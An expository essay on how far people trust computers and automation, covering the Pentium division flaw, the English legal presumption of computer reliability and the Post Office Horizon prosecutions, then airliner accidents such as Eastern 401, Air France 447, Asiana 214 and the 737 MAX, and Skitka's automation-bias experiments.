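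Fears about privacy were still strong at the end of the decade. *US weighs computers* (1980), in The Christian Science Monitor, reported on a national survey by the pollster Louis Harris. It found that 60% of Americans thought computers had improved the quality of life, but slightly more than half considered them a threat to privacy, and 80% believed they made it easier to obtain confidential information improperly. In Australia, *A survey of attitudes toward computers* found much concern about lost jobs, dehumanisation and the control computers could have over people's lives.

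People could have these fears and still believe that computers were accurate. A person may object to a credit data bank because its records are wrong or because a stranger can read accurate ones. Lee and See's distinction between performance and purpose fits the polls well, because many people trusted computers to add up correctly but distrusted what companies and governments would do with the results.

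### Why accuracy seemed a safe assumption

Computers do arithmetic more consistently than people do. A clerk who adds a column of 500 figures twice may get two different totals, while a working computer will get the same total every time. As the puzzle about Clarissa's brother showed, getting the same answer repeatedly doesn't prove it right. But the method for addition is known to be correct, so a computer that follows it exactly will also get the right total.

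Engineers also built machines that could detect some of their own faults. One simple method is to add a parity bit. The computer stores a character as eight bits, each a 0 or a 1, and adds a ninth bit that makes the number of 1s even. If a fault flips one bit, the number of 1s becomes odd and the machine can report an error. If two bits in the same character flip, the number stays even and the machine doesn't detect the fault. If each bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping, the probability of a single flip among the nine bits is about 9 × 10⁻⁶ and the probability of a double flip is about 36 × 10⁻¹², so the check misses about one damaged character in 250,000.

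But a parity check tests only whether the data has changed since it was entered. If a clerk types £1,000 where the customer owes £100, the check will still pass. If a programmer enters the wrong tax rate, every bill will be wrong in the same way.

Enthusiasts dealt with such cases by blaming people. Creative Computing complained that many readers had "the wrong notion about who causes computer mistakes". This is partly true, since programmers do write the faults into programs. But if every mistake is attributed to a programmer or an operator, no mistake can count as evidence against the claim that computers are accurate.

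What matters to customers is how often their bills are wrong. Suppose the hardware almost never fails, a program fault spoils one bill in a thousand, and clerks mistype one in a hundred. Then 0.999 × 0.99, or 98.9%, of bills are correct, and about 11 in every thousand are wrong. An engineer can therefore be right to call the machine practically perfect even when customers are right to complain about their bills.

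People may also infer that computers are accurate from their other achievements. The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby, writing for the Bar Council, suggests that computers seem intuitively to be very reliable because they can keep hearts beating and explore space. He points out that companies selling software don't promise such reliability in the small print. In July 2024 a fault in software from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. The company's terms offered the product "as-is" and without any warranty. Psychologists have since run experiments to test another possible reason people trust computers, a belief that they are objective.

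### One error in nine billion

By 1994 some buyers expected computer arithmetic to be exact. Intel's Pentium chip used a built-in table to divide numbers, but five of the table's entries were missing. The few divisions that needed those entries came out slightly wrong. For example, a flawed Pentium divided 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 and gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found the flaw while calculating with prime numbers and made it public that October.

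Intel estimated that one random division in nine billion would give a wrong result. At that rate, someone whose spreadsheet did about 900 divisions a day would encounter an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold Pentium computers but also had a stake in a rival chip, replied that spreadsheets often use numbers more likely to trigger the flaw. It estimated one error in 100 million divisions and assumed a little over four million divisions a day, which works out to an error about every 24 days. IBM stopped shipping its Pentium machines. In December Intel offered a new chip to any owner who asked and set aside $475 million to cover the costs of the flaw.

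Intel's error rate was 900 million times smaller than the 10% that Creative Computing had asked about, and buyers still would not accept it. They were partly angry about Intel's conduct. The company had discovered the flaw months before Nicely announced it, and at first offered replacements only to owners who could show they needed them. Most owners seem to have kept their chips even after Intel widened the offer. They could insist that a computer should divide correctly and still decide that theirs was accurate enough to rely on.

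A flawed Pentium gave the same wrong answer to the same division every time, so Nicely could not have found the fault by repeating the calculation. He needed an independent check, so he ran the calculation on a computer with an older chip. A person who disputes a bank's or an employer's records usually has no second computer to check them against.

### From proof to presumption in English law

English courts had to decide who should prove that a computer was working. The older rule, which the legal commentator David Allen Green sets out, was that courts presumed mechanical instruments to be in order unless there was evidence to the contrary. In 1984 Parliament reversed this for computers in criminal cases. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, which the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) quotes, excluded a statement in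 a computer-produced document unless somebody proved two things:

- There were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate.
- The computer had been operating properly at the relevant time, or any fault had not affected the accuracy of the document.

The proof could be slight. In *R v Shephard*, a shoplifting case reported in 1993, a store detective had searched the till rolls and found no record of the goods in the defendant's bag. The House of Lords held that a witness familiar with the tills could testify that they were working, and that the prosecution did not need an expert.

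Prosecutors still found the requirement a burden as computer evidence became more common. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that section 69 served "no useful purpose" and recommended repealing it without a replacement. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and from 2000 courts again presumed that a computer had been working correctly.

The presumption can be rebutted. Green compares it with the way courts treat a contract as genuine until someone shows that it is a fake. Once a defendant produces evidence that the computer may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it was working. Producing that evidence is difficult, and the Commission asked how realistic it was to expect a defendant to do so "without any knowledge of the working of the machine". It thought that very little evidence might be enough in such a case, and that "such a regime would work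 fairly".

*The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a Bentham's Gaze briefing that quotes these passages, argues that the Commission was wrong. Every large program contains bugs, and some bugs produce results that look normal. A defendant who has seen only a screen and a printout won't know which records would reveal a bug, and so can't ask for them. The briefing also criticises section 69 for assuming that a computer is either working or not, when a program can handle a million transactions correctly and fail on the next.

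In Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the barrister Paul Marshall attributes the Commission's mistake to the beliefs that an operator can usually see when a computer has made an error and that operators cause most errors themselves. Creative Computing had presented something close to the second belief as fact in 1975.

Repealing section 69 also saved time, so the repeal does not show how much lawmakers trusted computers. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* quotes a minister who resisted reform in 2024 on the grounds that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, so changing the burden of proof could impede prosecutors. The minister did not argue that computers are accurate, and the objection would hold even if they were often wrong. Kidron, a peer who wants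 the law changed, replied that if computer evidence is so pervasive, Parliament can't allow it to remain above the law.

The checking rule compares the cost of a check with the loss it is likely to prevent, which explains why prosecutors and defendants would see this differently. The prosecution pays for the check, while an innocent defendant suffers most of the loss if a wrong record goes unchallenged. A prosecutor who considers only her own costs will therefore check too little, whatever she believes about the computer.

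The same difficulty arises in civil disputes. In *Evidence from computers*, Stephen Mason describes acting for a Mr Job, who in 2009 disputed £2,100 in cash machine withdrawals. Mason expected the bank to argue that courts presume banking systems to be reliable, and his only material for a reply was a page and a half from his own textbook. The judge accepted that one should be wary of taking the presumption at face value but decided for the bank.

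### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999 the Post Office began to install Horizon, an accounting system from the computer company Fujitsu, in its branches. Most of the branches belonged to subpostmasters, who ran them as their own businesses. They entered each sale and payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should have:

shortfall = cash Horizon calculates − cash in the branch

A branch shows a shortfall if somebody has taken money, or if Horizon's figure is too high. In Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015, a screen did not clear after a member of staff recorded an £8,000 cash transfer. She pressed the key again several times, and Horizon recorded £32,000. The branch then appeared to be £24,000 short, although no money was missing.

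The Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters for theft and false accounting based on such shortfalls. Solicitors Journal reports more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, while Nina Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000. Solicitors Journal also notes that the Post Office had supported repealing section 69 when the Law Commission consulted on it.

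In 2018, 555 former subpostmasters took the Post Office to the High Court. Mr Justice Fraser ruled on Horizon's reliability in December 2019. His central finding, according to Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal*, was that software errors could have caused apparent shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal began overturning convictions in large numbers in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash most of the rest.

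A system can be accurate for nearly every branch and still mislead a court. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10,000 branches. In one year, 50 subpostmasters steal, and Horizon creates a false shortfall in another 50 branches. It is then right about 99.5% of the branches, but the subpostmasters in court all come from the 100 branches with a shortfall, and half of them are innocent. The court needs to know how often the system is right when it reports a shortfall, so its overall accuracy isn't a good reason to presume that it is right in these cases. The same problem arises whenever people are accused on the basis of a computer's own output.

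The subpostmasters couldn't supply the missing figure because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults. According to Solicitors Journal, evidence to the public inquiry showed that the Post Office knew of bugs that a subpostmaster would not have seen, but did not disclose them. Lee Castleton challenged the Post Office in a civil case and went bankrupt. Jo Hamilton pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge. No jury had to decide whether to believe the computer in her case, so the number of convictions is a poor measure of how much juries trusted Horizon.

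If people at the Post Office knew of the bugs, the organisation relied on Horizon in court without fully trusting it. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and warns that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. It also accepts that a change could better equip defendants to question the evidence against them.

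Critics disagree about how directly the presumption affected the Post Office prosecutions. Bentham's Gaze states that the Post Office relied on it. GoActuary's *On Trusting Technology* reports the campaign against the presumption, but says its writer knows of no case involving a subpostmaster in which anyone quoted it. Both accounts may be right, since lawyers rarely need to state an assumption that nobody present can dispute. But without explicit references to the presumption, it is difficult to say how many cases would have ended differently under the old law.

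An earlier Post Office program called Capture ran on personal computers in some branches between 1992 and 2000, almost entirely while section 69 was in force. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, has sent two convictions connected with Capture to the Court of Appeal. If the court finds that faulty Capture records led to those convictions, section 69's requirement to prove that a computer was operating properly did not protect the defendants. This may be because the testimony of a witness familiar with the system was enough to meet the requirement.

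The Post Office opposes the appeals. In *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, Karl Flinders quotes its chairman, Nigel Railton, who wrote in May 2026 that it was unclear how far the original cases had relied on Capture and that there seemed to be other evidence. The government's independent advisers on compensation called his arguments neither balanced nor persuasive. In *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade confirmed an independent investigation into the software used before Horizon and reported that more than 14,000 people had received over £1.7 billion in Horizon compensation by the end of September 2026.

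### What government has done about the presumption

In November 2020, a group of lawyers and computer scientists sent the Ministry of Justice a proposal to replace the presumption (IALS, *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence*, 2020). As Bentham's Gaze describes it, when a party has reasonable grounds for challenging important computer evidence, both sides would first search for records that any well-run system should have, such as a list of known bugs, audit reports and a change log. If those records are inadequate, or reveal many bugs or a relevant one, a fuller examination would follow. The proposal would directly address the defendant's lack of access and cost little in the many cases where nobody disputes the computer evidence.

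In January 2025 the ministry called for evidence on the presumption by April and said it would summarise the responses "in due course". It asked whether the presumption was still fit for purpose and how hard it was to rebut. It also proposed that any reform should cover evidence that software generates, including AI, but exclude what a device merely captures or records. The reform would then cover Horizon's accounts but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. Fraser, by then a judge of the Court of Appeal, agreed that the presumption needed replacing, but Computer Weekly's *Government calls for expert views on computer evidence* reports his warning that choosing a replacement was not simple.

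Members of the House of Lords tried to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill in February and March 2026. In February, GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reported that a minister, Lord Stockwood, had spoken of bringing the matter to a "logical conclusion". Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) shows that peers discussed a narrower plan in March, which involved changing the Criminal Procedure Rules that tell courts how to manage cases. One peer thanked the minister but complained that the plan left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place, and Kidron called it a "quick fix".

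One response to the ministry's call, from the research project Probable Futures, argues that section 69 and the presumption are both out of date. Criminal justice agencies have begun to use systems whose outputs are probabilistic, including generative AI that drafts witness statements and crime reports. Both rules depend on whether a computer was operating properly, but a language model can operate as its makers intended and still write a false sentence into a witness's statement.

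## Accident reports: pilots and flight automation

Air accident investigators usually have an independent record of events, which subpostmasters accused on the basis of Horizon's figures did not have. One recorder stores what the aircraft did, another stores the voices and sounds in the cockpit, and investigators can compare both with the way the automation works. They can often establish to the second what a crew did with a machine. They have more difficulty establishing what the crew believed, so a report may show clearly that pilots relied on automation but leave uncertain how much they trusted it.

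### What pilots had to take on trust

The American inventor Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an early autopilot near Paris in June 1914, flying past the judges with his hands in the air while his mechanic stood on a wing. The autopilot detected tilt with a spinning gyroscope, which keeps its orientation when the aircraft around it tilts, and moved the controls to level the aircraft. A pilot had to trust it to keep the wings level, but in clear weather he could see the horizon and take over at once. Long-distance pilots welcomed the help. Wiley Post used a Sperry autopilot to fly around the world alone in 1933, though he reportedly held a spanner tied to his finger so that it would wake him if he dozed off and dropped it.

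Automatic landing required more trust because it is most useful in fog, when the pilot can't see whether it is working. In June 1965 a Trident of British European Airways made the first automatic touchdown with fare-paying passengers aboard. British engineers aimed for no more than one fatal failure in ten million landings, and the Trident had three control channels, so that two could outvote a third that disagreed. Suppose each channel has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing during a landing. The chance that at least two fail is about

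3 × (1/10,000)² = 3 × 10⁻⁸

or one in 33 million. This holds only if the channels fail independently, since a single cause that affects all three would defeat the voting. Airlines first used the system in weather clear enough for pilots to watch it, so crews could gather evidence of its performance before they had to depend on it.

Pilots were slower to accept the ground proximity warning system, which the United States made compulsory for airliners in 1974. It measures the height above the ground and warns the crew if the aircraft gets too close. Miller, Holley and colleagues explain in *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck* (2025) that pilots did not fully trust it at first because it sensed only the terrain directly below and could miss a mountain ahead. Their doubts matched a real limitation, which a version from the 1990s removed. Even the early system seems to have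 saved many lives. Miller and colleagues cite a 2006 statement that, since 1974, no passenger had died in the United States because a crew flew a large, working airliner into the ground.

Pilots using the flight management computers of the early 1980s had to trust a plan as well as a machine. The crew types in a route, and the computer works out the descent and sends commands to the autopilot and the autothrottle, which controls engine power. If a pilot enters the wrong waypoint, the aircraft will still fly to it. In 1989 the psychologist Earl Wiener reported to NASA on pilots of the Boeing 757, one of the first airliners with such a computer. Most liked the automation, but many said it still surprised them. According to Wiener, pilots often asked what it was doing, why it was doing that and what it would do next.

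The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, introduced fly-by-wire with computer-enforced limits to airliners. The pilot's sidestick has no mechanical link to the surfaces that steer the aircraft. It sends signals to computers, which move the surfaces within those limits, so pilots had to trust software even when flying by hand. The aircraft had a hostile reception in France, where unions had already gone on strike over plans to fly it without a flight engineer. In June 1988, one crashed at an air show, killing three people. Investigators attributed the crash to the way the captain had flown, though he blamed the aircraft.

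Miller and colleagues surveyed 220 pilots online between November 2024 and August 2025, and 52% said they trusted AI to assist with pilot tasks, while 19% did not. The survey gave the modern version of the ground proximity warning as an example of simple AI, so some of this trust may be in a device that pilots have used for decades.

### Whether the pilot or the computer has the last word

Airbus and Boeing differ on whether pilots can override the flight computer's limits. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe Airbus's limits as hard and Boeing's as soft. In an A320 with everything working, a pilot who holds the sidestick fully to one side can bank to 67 degrees and no further. In the fly-by-wire Boeing 777, the control wheel begins to push back at about 35 degrees, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can bank more steeply.

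Kahn and colleagues reprint a summary of Airbus's and Boeing's principles for flight automation. Airbus's automation must keep the aircraft within its normal flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it can fly safely. Boeing's list says the pilot "is the final authority for the operation of the airplane". Airbus pilots therefore have to trust the designers to have foreseen every emergency that might require exceeding a limit, while Boeing's designers have to trust pilots to know when exceeding one would be fatal.

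Both companies' aircraft have good safety records, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that either philosophy can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to crews. The contrast is also less sharp in practice, and exceptions on both sides have played a part in fatal crashes. Airbus's computers stop enforcing most of their limits after certain failures, and Boeing later sold an airliner whose software repeatedly pushed the nose down while its pilots were trying to raise it.

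### Eastern 401: altitude hold switches off unnoticed

On the night of 29 December 1972, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 was approaching Miami with 176 people aboard. The green light that should have confirmed the nose wheel was down and locked did not come on. The crew abandoned the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west over the Everglades. The captain told the first officer, who was flying, to engage the autopilot. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what followed in its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973).

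The first officer removed the light fitting, which jammed when he tried to put it back. The captain sent the second officer into a bay below the cockpit to look at the nose gear. As he gave that order, 288 seconds before the crash, something slightly disturbed the aircraft's flight. The NTSB thought the captain might have leaned on the control wheel as he turned to speak. A push of 15 or 20 pounds, depending on which of two computers was in use, was enough to switch off altitude hold. The autopilot stayed on, but now it held the angle of the nose and let the altitude change. Normally, when this happened, one light went out and the letters "ALT" disappeared from two displays.

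The aircraft lost 100 feet and then levelled off. About two minutes later, one or both pilots began to reduce power, probably because they saw it was flying faster than they wanted. Altitude hold would have raised the nose to compensate, but without it the aircraft began to descend. A half-second chime sounded at 1,750 feet, and nobody mentioned it.

A controller in Miami then saw the flight's altitude shown as 900 feet on his radar display. He knew the display sometimes showed wrong altitudes for up to three radar sweeps, so he asked the crew how things were coming along. They asked to turn back to the airport and began the turn. Seconds before impact, the first officer said, "We're still at two thousand, right?" The crash killed 101 people, two of whom died days later.

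This is the clearest case of overreliance among the accidents described here. The first officer believed the autopilot was holding 2,000 feet, although his altimeter would have shown him that it wasn't. The NTSB attributed the accident to the crew's failure to monitor the instruments during the last four minutes of flight. It added that pilots had come to depend on autopilots more than designers and certifiers had expected.

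But trust is only part of the explanation. The crew were absorbed in a second task, which is when Parasuraman and Manzey would expect complacency. They also didn't know how small a push could change the aircraft's attitude in this mode. They had little chance to learn because Eastern did not allow its pilots to fly in it. The controller made the opposite mistake when he discounted a correct automated reading because the system had shown false ones before.

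### Air France 447: control returns to the pilots

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people aboard, was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet early on 1 June 2009. Two copilots were at the controls while the captain rested. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft had three sources of airspeed, but the ice affected them together, just as a single cause could defeat the Trident's three channels. Without consistent airspeed readings, the flight control computers also switched from normal law, which includes Airbus's hard limits, to a form of alternate law without stall protection.

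In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012. It found that the copilot who was flying had pulled the nose up abruptly and kept making nose-up inputs, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet. Such a climb uses up speed. If the engines only balance the drag, the relation is

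v₂² = v₁² − 2gh

where v₁ and v₂ are the speeds before and after, g is the acceleration of gravity and h is the height gained. An airliner cruising at 460 knots would lose about 80 knots by climbing 3,000 feet, and near its maximum altitude it has little speed to spare.

A recorded voice began repeating "stall" 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and the warning continued for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it. The airspeed displays recovered about 15 seconds after the warning began, but the pilot kept pulling the nose up. The captain returned to the cockpit just before the warning stopped. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and the measured speeds had become invalid again. The aircraft hit the ocean 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

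The warning had by then become misleading. When the measured speed was below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings the warning depended on, so it fell silent in the deepest part of the stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning began again. A pilot guided by the warning could have inferred that lowering the nose was the mistake.

The BEA could only infer what the pilots believed. It suggests the copilot who was flying may have feared the aircraft was going too fast, and at one point he said he had the impression they had speed. He may also have shared "the common belief that the aeroplane could not stall". That belief is nearly true in normal law. If he held it, his trust lacked temporal specificity, because he did not trust the aircraft less when it lost its stall protection. The flight director, a pair of crossbars on his display that show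 where to point the nose, may also have misled him. It kept disappearing and returning, and at times it indicated that he should raise the nose.

The autopilot had switched itself off with a warning, so this was not overreliance on it. The pilots failed to act on a correct stall warning, which was underreliance if they heard the warning and doubted it. They may also have followed wrong guidance from the crossbars, which would be a commission error. The BEA studied earlier cases of lost airspeed and found that almost all the crews who heard the stall warning had considered it surprising and irrelevant.

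### Asiana 214: the pilots misunderstand a mode

On 6 July 2013, Asiana 214, a Boeing 777 with 307 people aboard, approached San Francisco in good weather. According to AINonline's *Asiana 214*, the pilot flying was an Airbus A320 captain with 33 hours on the 777, and the pilot beside him a newly qualified instructor. The aircraft was too high. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode that takes the aircraft to an altitude set by the crew. That altitude was above the aircraft, so it began to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.

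NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* explains that the autothrottle went into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed, when a pilot pulled back the thrust levers. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. At 500 feet, the speed had fallen to the correct 137 knots, which may have made the problem easy to miss. At that speed, the correct 3-degree approach path requires a descent of about 725 feet per minute. The aircraft was descending at 1,200 feet per minute with its engines idling, and neither the autothrottle nor a pilot was keeping the speed up.

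The crew realised at about 200 feet that they were too low and too slow, but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet. The aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway and its tail broke off, and three passengers died.

The pilots survived, so there is more direct evidence of what they believed than in the Air France case. In *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, Roger Cox, who worked on the investigation, reports that all three pilots said in interviews that they believed the autothrottle should have engaged by itself and held the selected speed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing* quotes the pilot flying, who thought the autothrottle was "always working". The pilots had reason to blame the machine after the crash, but the recorded flight fits what they said.

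In another mode, the autothrottle would have done what the pilots expected. The NTSB found that it would have returned to controlling speed if both pilots' flight directors had been off at the same time, but they never were.

The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight* (2014) describes filings in which Asiana blamed both its pilots and the autothrottle, while Boeing blamed only the pilots. The NTSB put the main blame on the crew but said that the systems' complexity and Boeing's and Asiana's inadequate explanations of them had contributed. AINonline reports that other airlines had told a board member that their pilots did not understand the mode well. Cox replied that Boeing had used the same logic in its wide-body aircraft since the early 1980s. Thirty years of use suggests that most crews can manage with this logic, but crews that rarely meet the exception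 could manage without understanding it.

Asiana 214 is a case of overreliance, though the autothrottle did not break down. The pilots trusted it to maintain airspeed, which it did in most modes but not in the one they had selected. The NTSB attributed their failure to watch the airspeed to automation reliance, expectation, workload and fatigue.

### The 737 MAX: software the pilots had not heard of

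Boeing fitted the 737 MAX with larger engines, whose size and position tended to make the nose rise in some manoeuvres. To counter this, the company added software called MCAS. When a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The software used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

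On 29 October 2018, one of the angle-of-attack sensors on Lion Air 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The final report by Indonesia's investigators (2019) describes how MCAS, an automated flight-control system, pushed the nose down, the captain used switches on his control wheel to bring it up, and after a pause MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than twenty times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea with 189 people aboard.

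The previous evening, another crew had the same fault in the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot in the spare seat, they switched off the motor that moves the tail and completed the flight. Boeing had assumed that any crew would respond this way within a few seconds. But when it tested this assumption, it simulated the movement of the tail without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. Kahn and colleagues quote the NTSB's later conclusion that on all three flights, two of which crashed, pilots' responses "did not match the assumptions" behind Boeing's hazard ratings.

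Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing another 157 people. By then Boeing and the FAA had told airlines how to respond, and the pilots switched off the motor that moved the tail, as instructed. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand, and after they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The Lion Air pilots could not have trusted MCAS too much, because they did not know it existed, and they fought it when it acted. If they misplaced their trust, it was in the people who had approved the aircraft. Boeing trusted a single sensor and trusted pilots to diagnose an unfamiliar failure within seconds. The FAA delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing and trusted the company's work. Kahn and colleagues suggest that Boeing may have violated its own principle of designing for what pilots have learned from training and experience.

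### Skills that fade and skills nobody taught

Kahn and colleagues report concern after the Air France crash that Airbus's protections had made pilots dependent on automation and eroded their skills. Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skills they don't practise supports this concern. However, the BEA's findings suggest that the two copilots had never learned some of those skills. They had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. They had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet and when they expected the warning. At cruising altitude, the margin between normal flight and the stall warning is much smaller. An internal review at Air France also found that some long-haul pilots and some trained from scratch for airline work had poor flying skills, which might reflect either too little practice or too little training.

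Stephen Casner, a psychologist at NASA, tried to find out which skills fade and which last. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) describes how his team put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The researchers first switched off the autopilot, so the pilots steered by following the flight director. Next they switched off the flight director, so the pilots had to use their instruments to decide where to steer. Finally they switched off everything, and the pilots had to keep track in their heads of where they were and where they should be going.

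The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft reasonably well, but they had more serious trouble keeping track of their position. When the researchers made an instrument fail, pilots usually noticed the problem but were poor at diagnosing it. Casner compares hand flying to riding a bicycle, which people learn by repetition and seldom forget, while troubleshooting requires deliberate thought and needs practice.

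Every two minutes the researchers also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. The researchers concluded that how well pilots retain their thinking skills may depend on how actively they supervise the automation. In another 2014 study, Casner and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler found that automation freed pilots to think ahead about the flight, but that their minds wandered more when everything was going to plan.

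These results partly contradict Bainbridge, who expected the operator's physical control to deteriorate as well. They are weaker evidence that automation caused the problems, because Casner's team did not test the same pilots before they began to use automation, and some may never have been good at troubleshooting. Sixteen pilots is a reasonable number for an expensive simulator study, as John Hansman of MIT told Inside Science, but a sample that small leaves any link between pilots' attention and their skills uncertain.

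The US regulator's 2013 review of flight deck automation drew on more evidence. A working group of regulators, airlines, manufacturers and researchers examined 46 accidents and serious incidents, more than 700 voluntary reports, and observations from over 9,000 ordinary flights. It found that pilots sometimes relied too much on automated systems and were reluctant to intervene, and that they made mistakes in selecting modes and flying by hand. But the group's first finding was that pilots often reduce risk by adapting to changes and dealing with malfunctioning equipment, which investigators who study only crashes would seldom see.

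### The flights that produce no report

Suppose, with invented numbers, that airlines would have 30 crashes in 100 million flights without a certain automatic system. The system prevents 24 of them and causes 4 new ones, so there are 10 crashes. Investigators will report on all 10 and find that the system caused 40% of them, but they will not report on the 24 crashes it prevented. A reader of the reports could conclude that the system is dangerous, although it cut crashes by two thirds.

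For the same reason, accident reports can't show how common overreliance is. Thousands of crews may have trusted an autothrottle in the wrong mode, noticed the speed falling and corrected it. Other crews may have trusted it too little and so flown less accurately, without causing anything an investigator would examine. The reports do show that overreliance can contribute to a crash even when the users are highly trained and the machine works as its makers intended.

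To see whether automation has made flying safer, one has to count flights as well as crashes. Airbus publishes annual accident statistics that divide jets into four generations:

- The first airliners of the 1950s and early 1960s, with simple autopilots.
- Jets from the mid-1960s with more integrated automatic flight systems.
- Jets from the early 1980s with flight management computers and electronic displays.
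- Jets since 1988 with fly-by-wire and computer-enforced protection of the flight envelope.

Each generation has had a lower fatal accident rate than the one before. In recent editions, the ten-year average for the fourth generation has been less than one fatal accident in ten million flights, while the rate for the third has been at least twice as high. Airbus has an interest in this comparison because it pioneered the fourth generation and sells aircraft in it. Airbus puts the 737 MAX in the third generation because it lacks fly-by-wire envelope protection, so the two MCAS crashes count against the less automated group even though new software played a central part in them. The Air France A330 and the Asiana 777 both belong to the fourth generation.

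Much else changed along with the automation. Newer jets have better engines, their crews train in better simulators and learn to work as a team, and improved terrain warnings have spread across most of the fleet. Different airlines also fly them. Suppose that well-run airlines have 0.1 fatal accidents per million flights and badly run ones 0.5, whatever they fly. If well-run airlines make 90% of the flights in new jets but only half of those in old ones, the rates per million flights will be

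new jets: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14

old jets: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.30

The new jets would look more than twice as safe even if their automation made no difference.

The kinds of accident that declined are better evidence of automation's effect than the totals. In Airbus's figures, third-generation jets, which have moving maps and terrain warnings, have far fewer crashes in which the crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. Fourth-generation jets have far fewer crashes in which the crew loses control in flight, which envelope protection should prevent. Better airlines alone would not obviously produce this pattern, so automation has probably prevented many more deaths than it has caused, though the statistics don't establish how many. Pilots who trust automation in general still need to know which mode it is in.

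## Experiments with conventional automated aids

Accident reports can't show what a crew would have done without its automation. Experimenters can give an automated aid to some people, withhold it from others, and compare how the two groups handle the same events. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who coined the term automation bias, ran experiments of this kind for NASA to learn whether an aid makes people miss problems they would otherwise notice.

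### An imperfect aid beside perfect gauges

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep two symbols aligned, which took almost constant attention. Meanwhile, a square moved across a map, and they had to press a button whenever it passed a waypoint. They also had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone. The gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so anyone who looked away for too long missed the event.

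Half the students also had an automated aid, which displayed a message when something needed a response. Over 100 events, it gave a correct instruction for 88, a wrong instruction for six, and no message for the other six. Skitka therefore describes it as 94% reliable at announcing events and 94% reliable in its instructions. The researchers warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways, but told them that the gauges and the map were always right. Afterwards, all of them remembered that the gauges were accurate.

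| Events | Average score with the aid | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that it did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 for which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka doesn't report a separate score for the unaided students on the six events with wrong instructions, but their other scores imply that it was about six. She counted any button press as a success for the unannounced events, because it showed that the student had noticed something.

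The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while the unaided students missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a gauge or the map contradicted each one. Only one student rejected all six, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The aid still helped overall, because it led to about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the others.

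A less reliable aid could have done more harm than good. On the ordinary events the aid raised the chance of a correct response by 0.127. When it failed, it lowered that chance by about 0.38 if it gave no message and 0.65 if it gave a wrong instruction, or 0.515 on average. If a fraction f of events are failures, divided equally between the two kinds, and people behave the same way at every failure rate, the aid stops helping when

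(1 − f) × 0.127 = f × 0.515

which gives f ≈ 0.20. The aid in the experiment failed on 12% of events. This calculation treats every event as equally important, as the experiment did. In a real cockpit, one missed engine fire would outweigh many prompt responses to waypoints.

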